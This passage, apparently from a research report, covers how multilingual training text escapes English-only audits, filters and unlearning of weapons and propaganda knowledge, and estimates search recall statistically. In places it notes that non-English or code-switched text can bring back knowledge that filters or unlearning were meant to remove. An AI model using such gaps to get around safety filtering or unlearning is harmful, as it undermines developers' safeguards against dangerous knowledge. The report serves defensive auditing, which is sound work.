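A simple formula shows where missed text could still make a difference. Let f_L be the number of documents in language L that state a fact, and let t_L, between 0 and 1, be how much each of them counts towards an English answer. The effective number of documents is then:

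f = f_English + Σ_L ( t_L × f_L )

The sum runs over the languages other than English. For the toxicity of hydrogen cyanide, f_English is so large that the other terms hardly matter. But suppose 30 English documents and 200 German ones describe a weapon. If t is 0.5 for German, the effective number is 130, which is above OLMo's English threshold of 108. If t is 0.1, the number is only 50. Someone who searches only in English would count just the 30 and conclude that the model probably hasn't learned about the weapon. None of these studies measures t, and larger models probably need fewer documents, so the example only illustrates how text missed by an English search can determine whether a model learns a rare fact.

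### Training in one language and testing in another

Experimenters can choose the text a model learns from by training it further themselves. In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) trained models further on English text about Harry Potter and on facts about 200 invented authors. The models' English answers improved, but their answers in French, German, Spanish and Italian still lagged behind. The invented authors are the better test because facts about them could not have been in the models' earlier training data.

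Their best-known result, a drop in GPT-4's accuracy from 81.8% to 68.6%, is weaker evidence. They measured it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, after putting each question and its answer options into a random mix of five languages. The models tended to avoid options that weren't in English, even correct ones. When only a wrong option was in another language, the models scored higher than on the all-English test. Five worked examples in the mixed format raised GPT-4's accuracy to 77.7%, so much of the drop seems to come from the unfamiliar format rather than missing knowledge.

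Chua and colleagues also lowered the barrier by training models on ordinary Wikipedia text that kept switching between languages. The models' scores on the Harry Potter quiz rose in several languages, including some that weren't in the training text. A keyword search suggests that the text didn't mention Harry Potter, so the models must already have had knowledge that they couldn't use. Anyone could train an open-weight model the same way to reach knowledge from text that an audit missed.

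Studies of benchmark contamination suggest stronger transfer. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes training models of about 7 billion parameters on translated test questions. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), which studies the same problem with Arabic, this training raised the models' scores on the original English tests, and the usual detection methods missed the contamination. The translated benchmark questions in Apertus's fine-tuning data could therefore have raised its English scores too.

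Two differences may explain why these results show more transfer between languages than those of Goldman and colleagues. The contamination experiments used multiple-choice questions, for which a model only has to recognise the right answer, while the Wikipedia questions require it to produce a name. The experimenters also trained the models intensively on one benchmark in one language at a time, whereas a web page about a poison is one among billions. The contamination results show that text in one language can change answers in another, but not how often this happens with ordinary pages.

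Making a model unlearn information in one language may not remove it in others. In *Learn and Unlearn* (2024), researchers trained models on fake information in different languages and then tried to make them unlearn it. Unlearning in English worked for questions in high-resource languages. For questions in low-resource languages, unlearning in the language of the fake text worked better. Unlearning in several languages still tended to push the information into other languages instead of removing it. A developer who makes a model unlearn something in English and tests it only in English could easily conclude, wrongly, that the information is gone.

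Work on newer models is also discouraging. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited six models, including Qwen3-8B, to stop them complying with harmful requests. They tested 100 requests in nine languages. The edits carried over to only some other languages, and only with some combinations of model and method. In English, some of the apparent successes were outputs that repeated a single word, which the safety classifier counted as safe. The study tested how models respond to requests, so a failed edit doesn't show that the underlying knowledge stayed in one language.

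### Chinese state media

Propaganda is likely to be concentrated in one language. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace it from the training data to models' answers. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, which has 189 million documents, using whole articles as queries instead of a word list. The queries included 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Communist Party doctrine.

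The project's web page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, describes a program that lists every run of five consecutive words in each document. The program then compares the lists from two documents using cosine similarity, which here measures shared wording rather than shared meaning. The search matched over 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from the Chinese Wikipedia.

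The share was much higher among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, where between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a search by web address would have missed most of them. An English query list would also have missed most of them. The method can't find paraphrases or translations, and it covers only two channels of state influence, so the real share of state-influenced text is probably higher. However, some matching pages may quote a script to criticise it.

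To see how such text affects a model, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its training data, on up to 64,000 more documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a smaller effect, as did random Chinese web pages. The scripted articles also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. The effect was weaker in Korean and also appeared in English.

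The 6,400 articles amount to only 0.2% of the matching documents in CulturaX. Even so, the experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model, because these articles came at the end of training and the training data contained little other Chinese text.

Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, shown in a common language, without knowing which prompt language had produced each one. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was close to 50%. When a language model judged the answers to questions about China, the figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The percentage was higher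 for the bigger model from each company. Real users' questions gave similar results.

The researchers also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English. This is only a correlation, as the researchers say, and Chinese text could be more favourable to China for reasons other than state control. The training experiment makes their explanation more plausible but can't rule out the others. They report that their main tests of commercial models gave the same results with the newest models available at publication in 2026.

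These results are compatible with fairly good transfer of facts between languages. When someone asks in English about China's government, the model can draw on plenty of English text, which reduces the influence of the Chinese text, whereas a fact found only in Chinese has no English text to offset it. An auditor who tests for propaganda in English will therefore probably see some influence, but less than a Chinese speaker would.

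Testing in several languages could stop revealing state influence if a company translated every prompt into English internally. Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the difference between languages without removing the influence.

### What an English-only filter leaves behind

Developers can use the same kind of word list to remove text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on weapons-related biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text, and compared them on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related but less dangerous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the model with the strictest filter scored 39.9%, with little loss of general ability. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million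 tokens of relevant text, whereas models with other safeguards gained it much sooner.

The filter has two stages. A list of 6,178 terms comes first, and any document with at least two of them goes on to a classifier, a small language model that makes the final decision. The other 91.58% of documents stay in the training data without further review. If b_L is the share of relevant documents in language L that the list catches, and c_L is the share of those that the classifier then flags, the recall of the whole filter is:

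recall_L = b_L × c_L

The classifier can raise precision, but it can't recover anything that the list missed. For the two main filtered models, the researchers filtered the first 500 billion tokens with the list alone and removed everything it flagged. They used the classifier for only one of these models, in a final stage of 50 billion tokens.

In tests on labelled documents, the list caught about 98% of the relevant ones, but that figure applies to English. A language model extracted the terms from biomedical papers, and a published sample of 100 consists of English phrases, Latin names and technical codes. Some of these work in other languages, since German and Spanish papers also use the tick's Latin name "Ixodes ricinus", and codes for genes and cell lines rarely change. Research papers in other languages therefore have some chance of containing two of the terms, while a forum post in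 everyday Russian has almost none.

The experiment doesn't show how much this matters, because its main corpus, DCLM, is in English, with at most some stray text in other languages. Suppose a developer used the same list on a multilingual corpus with 6,000 relevant documents in English and 4,000 in other languages. If the list caught 98% of the English documents and 20% of the others, and the classifier made no mistakes, the filter would miss 120 English documents and 3,200 in other languages. Its overall recall would be 67%, and 96% of the relevant documents left in the corpus would not be in English.

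Such a filter leaves facts that once occurred in many languages almost entirely outside English, a situation that Goldman and colleagues had to search Wikipedia to find. If transfer between languages is strong, the model's score on an English test stays high, and the developer sees that the filter has failed. With weak transfer, the English score falls almost as far as it would with a perfect filter, even though someone who asks in Russian can still get the knowledge.

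O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. If so, missing a few thousand documents about weapons could undo much of the benefit. Filtering in any language also has a limit, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. A model with a search tool could find a Russian page and answer in English, as Gemini did when it had the source text.

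The simplest fix is to skip the list for text in other languages and send every document to a classifier. Classifying the 8.42% of documents that the list flagged in the main corpus would take 6.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. Classifying the whole corpus would take about 8.2 × 10²⁰ at the same rate, or 2.6% of the computation for training. The classifier would have to be multilingual.

A direct test of English-only filtering would need at least three models trained on the same bilingual corpus: one unfiltered, one filtered with an English list, and one filtered with lists in both languages. Asking each model questions in both languages would show how much knowledge remains after English-only filtering and whether the model uses it when answering in English. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 processor-hours to train, so three of that size would take about 47,000.

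## Measuring what a search across languages has missed

The amount of text a search misses partly determines how much a model could have learned from that text. You can't find that amount by counting the hits or reading them closely.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from inside the results can't put any useful limit on what a search missed. A search could return the same results from two corpora, one in which every unreturned document is irrelevant and another in which every one is relevant. An auditor who sees only those results can't tell the two apart, so any limit she reports has to allow for the second unless she has evidence from outside the results.

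### Testing with known documents

An auditor can test a search against relevant documents they already know are in the corpus. Medical researchers often test literature searches this way. *Optimizing literature search in systematic reviews* explains that they measure relative recall, the share of a known pool of relevant documents that the search finds.

Linked Wikipedia articles make a convenient pool. The auditor picks articles on poisons, follows the links to other languages, and looks up each web address in the corpus to confirm that the article is there. She then runs the search and calculates, for each language L:

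known-item recall_L = known documents found in L / known documents present in L

The numbers here are invented:

| Language | Known documents | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60 | 57 | 95% | 86–98% |
| German | 50 | 41 | 82% | 69–90% |
| Arabic | 20 | 11 | 55% | 34–74% |

The intervals cover only chance variation. A bigger problem is that testing on Wikipedia makes the search look better than it is, because Wikipedia articles use standard spelling and usually have the right language label. If the auditor took her query list from Wikidata, the test is also partly circular, because names in Wikidata often match Wikipedia titles. Recall on forum posts is probably much lower.

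Tuning a search on the documents used to test it also inflates measured recall. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, a survey of marine research, refined its search terms against a list of 30 important articles. The final search found 29 of them, which the survey reports as 96.7% comprehensiveness. That figure is weak evidence of how well the search finds articles outside the list. An auditor can avoid this problem by refining her queries on half of the known documents and measuring recall on the other half.

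An auditor should also include documents originally written in the language, rather than translations. *NeuCLIRTech* (Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) provides technical documents written in Chinese, with 110 queries and 35,962 relevance judgments. She could index this collection and test her method on it, although the test wouldn't reveal labelling errors in the corpus she is auditing.

A search needs to be tested separately in each language. *MLAIRE* (2026) compares search systems on passages that exist in several languages. On the XQuAD collection, the word-matching formula BM25 placed the version in the query's language among the first 20 results 98.56% of the time, but found only 13.94% of all the language versions. For the multilingual-e5-large model, the figures were 99.87% and 72.59%. The two systems would have looked almost equal if they had been tested only in the query's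 language.

The auditor can imitate messier text by romanising the known documents or misspelling their key terms, then check whether the search still finds them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that if a search finds one altered copy of each of 300 randomly drawn relevant documents, it misses at most 1.22% of such copies, with 97.5% confidence. This limit applies only to the kinds of alteration tested, and Wikipedia articles are not a random sample of relevant documents.

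### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture began as a way to count wild animals. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then see how many of a second catch have marks. *No one data source captures all* uses the method to estimate how many maternal deaths an Indonesian reporting system missed. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ relevant documents, and n₁₂ of these appear in both, the estimated total is:

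N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

Suppose translated queries find 400 relevant documents, embeddings find 300, and 200 are in both sets. The translated queries found two-thirds of the documents that the embeddings found. If they also found two-thirds of all relevant documents in the corpus, there are 400 × 300 / 200 = 600 in total. Together, the two searches found 500 different documents, so their combined recall would be 83%.

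The formula is unreliable when the overlap is small. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's version:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (n₁₂ + 1) − 1

This barely changes the example above, but with 12 and 8 documents and an overlap of 2, it lowers the estimate from 48 to 38. It also gives an estimate when the overlap is zero, though not a precise one.

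Both formulas assume that the searches are independent, meaning that a document missed by one search is no more likely than any other document to be missed by the second. Romanised text breaks this assumption. Suppose the corpus also holds 300 relevant romanised documents that neither search can find. The true total is then 900 and the true recall is 56%, but the three counts stay the same, so the estimates are still 600 and 83%.

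The error stays large even if both searches find a little of the difficult text. For example, if there are 500 clean documents and 500 messy ones, and each search independently finds 80% of the clean ones and 10% of the messy ones, then each finds 450 documents, and 325 are found by both. The formula estimates a total of 623 instead of 1,000, so the 575 documents found appear to be 92% of the total when they are 57.5%. Combining languages in one calculation causes the same error if both searches work best in English, so the auditor should make a separate estimate for each language.

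Two searches can also overlap too little, which makes the estimated total too high. This happens, for example, when the translated list finds pages that name a poison and the embeddings find pages that describe it without naming it. The auditor usually can't tell from the counts which error is larger.

With several searches, she can use Chao's estimator, which uses the number of documents found once, twice and so on to estimate how many were missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses it to decide when reviewers of a large collection can stop reading. In simulations, one cautious version reached about the same recall as earlier methods with less reading. But the estimate still can't account for documents that no search can find.

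### Sampling what the search didn't return

The most direct check is to read a random sample of the documents that the search left behind. Lawyers call this an elusion sample. If the auditor reads n documents and none is relevant, the upper limit on the share of relevant documents, with 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an auditor samples 3,000 of the documents a search did not return and finds no relevant ones, the upper limit on the share of unreturned documents that are relevant is about 0.1%. Among a billion unreturned documents, that allows for up to a million relevant ones. If the search found 50,000 relevant documents, the auditor can guarantee a recall of only about 5%.

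A larger sample helps only in proportion to its size. To show that the search missed fewer than 1,000 relevant documents among the billion it didn't return, the auditor would have to read about three million of them without finding a relevant one. At ten seconds each, that takes over 8,000 hours. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid method can do fundamentally better. The number of documents she must read to rule out M missed documents among N₀ unreturned ones always grows with N₀/M, even if she chooses each document based on the previous ones.

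The method works much better on small collections where relevant documents are common. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes the usual design, which samples both the returned and the unreturned documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with 100,000 sentences, of which a search returns 30,000. Reviewers read 500 of these and find 100 relevant, so the results contain at least 4,983 relevant sentences. They also read 300 of the other 70,000. The guaranteed recall depends heavily on what they find there:

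| Relevant sentences among the 300 | Most that the search could have missed | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 853 | 85% |
| 1 | 1,287 | 79% |
| 2 | 1,668 | 75% |

The guarantee holds only if the auditor finalizes the search before she opens the sample. If she finds a new word for a poison in a missed document, she should add it to the list, but she then needs a fresh sample to measure the improved search.

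The upper limit on missed documents also assumes that reviewers recognise every relevant document. If they recognise at least 80%, dividing the limit by 0.8 accounts for those they overlook, so a limit of one million becomes 1.25 million. This matters most for languages that reviewers can read only through machine translation.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of the statistics used to sell legal search software, warns against vague claims about margins of error. It points out that a "margin of error of ±2%" at 95% confidence just means a random sample of 2,400 documents. In a corpus of a billion documents, 2% is 20 million, so such a sample is nearly useless for finding rare text.

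### Sampling by language and topic

A single sample from the whole corpus contains few documents in smaller languages. If 1% of the documents the search didn't return are in Arabic, a random sample of 3,000 of them includes about 30 in Arabic. If none of those 30 is relevant, up to 9.5% of the unreturned Arabic documents could still be relevant. A separate sample of 3,000 per language lowers this limit to 0.1%, but covering 50 languages then means reading 150,000 documents, which takes over 400 hours.

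Sampling by topic puts the reading where misses are likely. In this invented example, a search missed 450 relevant documents among 20 million unreturned Arabic ones. A random sample of 3,000 would probably contain none of them. But suppose a rough classifier has put 400 of the 450 into a group of 200,000 documents about chemistry, medicine and crime. A sample of 3,000 from that group would contain about six:

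| Group | Documents | Read | Relevant | Estimated misses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, medicine and crime | 200,000 | 3,000 | 6 | 400 | 870 |
| Everything else | 19.8 million | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 24,300 |

The estimate of 400 is close to the truth, and the six documents may reveal search terms missing from the query list. The combined upper limit, at 95% confidence, is still about 25,200, because nearly that many misses could be scattered among the other 19.8 million documents. Sampling by topic therefore improves the estimate far more than it lowers the upper limit.

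Documents on which language identifiers disagree should form another group. Šuppa and colleagues selected Czech and mixed-language documents from the Slovak part of FineWeb2, and all of them were in this group. That result is partly circular, because a language model used the disagreements to write the selection rules. Šuppa and colleagues also say they don't know the recall of any of their rules.

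### Combining search methods

Adding a search method can't lower recall, but it does add documents to review. What matters is how many relevant documents the new method finds that the others missed. If g_j is the share of the still-missing relevant documents that method j finds, the combined recall is:

recall = 1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)(1 − g₃) …

Suppose a translated list finds 60% of the relevant documents in a language. Adding romanised spellings finds a quarter of the rest, and embeddings find half of what remains. The share missed is 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.15, so combined recall is 85%. A second embedding model might find 70% of the documents on its own but add almost nothing, because the earlier searches had already found nearly all of them.

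To estimate these shares, the auditor needs relevant documents that she found independently of the searches. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that the estimates become less precise with each method, because fewer documents remain to be found. If the first two methods miss five of 50 known documents, she can test the third on only those five.

Even professionally built test collections have a similar gap. *NeuCLIRBench* (Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues, 2025) provides 250,128 judgments across about 150 queries, but nobody can judge every article for every query. Researchers usually count unjudged documents as irrelevant, so a relevant document that no system found doesn't lower any system's measured recall.

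### The recall formula with numbers

These estimates can fill in the recall formula from the start of the report, in which s is a language's share of the relevant documents, i the chance that the index includes a document, q the chance that the right list runs over it, and m the chance that the list matches. All the numbers in this table are invented, for a corpus with 10,000 relevant documents in three languages:

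| Language | s | i | q | m | s × i × q × m | Relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.397 | 3,969 |
| Russian | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.133 | 1,330 |
| Hindi | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.014 | 144 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | 0.544 | 5,443 |

Overall recall is 54%, compared with 40% for the English list alone. The next table shows how many percentage points the total would gain if the auditor raised one factor to 1 and left the rest unchanged:

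| Language | Complete index (i) | Right list for every document (q) | Perfect matching (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.4 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Russian | 3.3 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Hindi | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The auditor should start with the Russian query list. The index already includes most of the Russian documents and their labels are mostly right, so better query terms would raise recall immediately. Hindi has by far the lowest recall, at 9.6%, but improving only the index, the labels or the query terms would add little, because the other two would still exclude most documents. Fixing all three would add 13.6 points. If the audit is specifically about Hindi propaganda, the Hindi work should still come first.

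The shares s have to come from the recall estimates rather than from the hits, because Hindi supplies only 2.6% of the relevant documents found but 15% of those in the corpus. Dividing the 144 relevant Hindi documents found by the estimated recall of 0.096 gives an estimated total of 1,500. When recall is this low, a small error in it changes the total a lot. If recall were 5%, the total would be 2,880.

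Capture-recapture and random sampling measure recall only within the index, so the auditor has to multiply the result by i to get recall for the whole corpus. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* makes the same point about legal review, where recall estimates also have to include relevant documents that an initial keyword search discarded. The Apertus index leaves out about 43% of the training tokens, so even a perfect search of it would have a recall of about 57% for the whole corpus if relevant text were spread evenly.

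### What medical and legal reviewers have learned

Systematic reviewers, who try to find every study of a medical question, have dealt with language for longer than corpus auditors have. The Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes many of these reviews, recommends that reviewers look for trials in any language where possible, according to *Should we search Chinese biomedical databases when performing systematic reviews?*. In practice, a search without language restrictions still finds mostly English studies:

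- *The prevalence of and factors associated with inclusion of non-English language studies* cites an assessment of 300 Cochrane reviews. In 39% of them, the reviewers explicitly searched for non-English studies, but only 15% of the reviews included any.
- In *Grey literature in systematic reviews*, which covers child health, 128 of 129 reviews searched for non-English studies and 15 included any. These made up 34 of 780 studies.
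- *Language bias in orthodontic systematic reviews* found no explicit language restriction in 135 of 174 reviews. Across all 174, only 98 of 2,568 studies were not in English.

Given these figures, a statement such as "we searched all languages" can't replace a recall estimate. The searches may still have missed little, because most trials in these fields may be in English.

Missing foreign-language documents may do more harm in an audit for weapons information than in a medical review. The audit may depend on a few documents, whereas a medical review combines many studies to estimate an effect, so one missing study may hardly change the result. *Should we search Chinese biomedical databases when performing systematic reviews?* cites an analysis that found no evidence of bias from restricting reviews of conventional medicine to English, but that finding offers little reassurance for an audit.

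The review protocol *Characteristics of Occupational Therapy Interventions to Promote Healthy Aging* describes a practice worth copying. The reviewers plan to translate non-English papers with Google Translate, have a native speaker check the translations when one is available, and report any translations that nobody could check. They also plan to report the number and sources of these papers.

Such checks can catch serious errors even when translations are good overall. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) translated English privacy policies into the EU's official languages. A legal expert reviewed samples in French, German and Croatian and found that the translations largely kept the legal meaning, but a few had critical omissions or mistranslations. The review gives little reason to trust the translations into the other languages, which it did not cover.

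Published work on legal review is more useful for its methods of measuring recall than for its advice on languages. One such method, sampling the documents a search did not return, works the same way in any language as long as someone can read the sample.

### What to report for each language

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues report neither recall nor, for most languages, the amount of text they searched. An audit report should give at least these details, shown here with invented entries that match the formula example:

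| Item | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Text indexed | 80% of documents | 40% of documents |
| Label accuracy | 190 of 200 known Russian pages had the right label | 60 of 100 known Hindi pages, including romanised ones |
| Query list | 17 compounds, 410 strings | 17 compounds, 150 strings, 60 of them romanised |
| Reviewers | Two native speakers, one of them a chemist | One native speaker without chemistry training |
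| Estimated recall | 38% (57 of 150 known documents; 95% interval 31–46%) | 10% (5 of 52 known documents; 95% interval 4–21%) |

The report should also explain where the known documents came from and whether anyone used them to improve the list. If they came from Wikipedia, readers should treat the recall figure as an upper limit. For a language without an estimate, the entry should read "not measured", because readers could easily mistake a blank cell or a low hit count for evidence that the text is clean.
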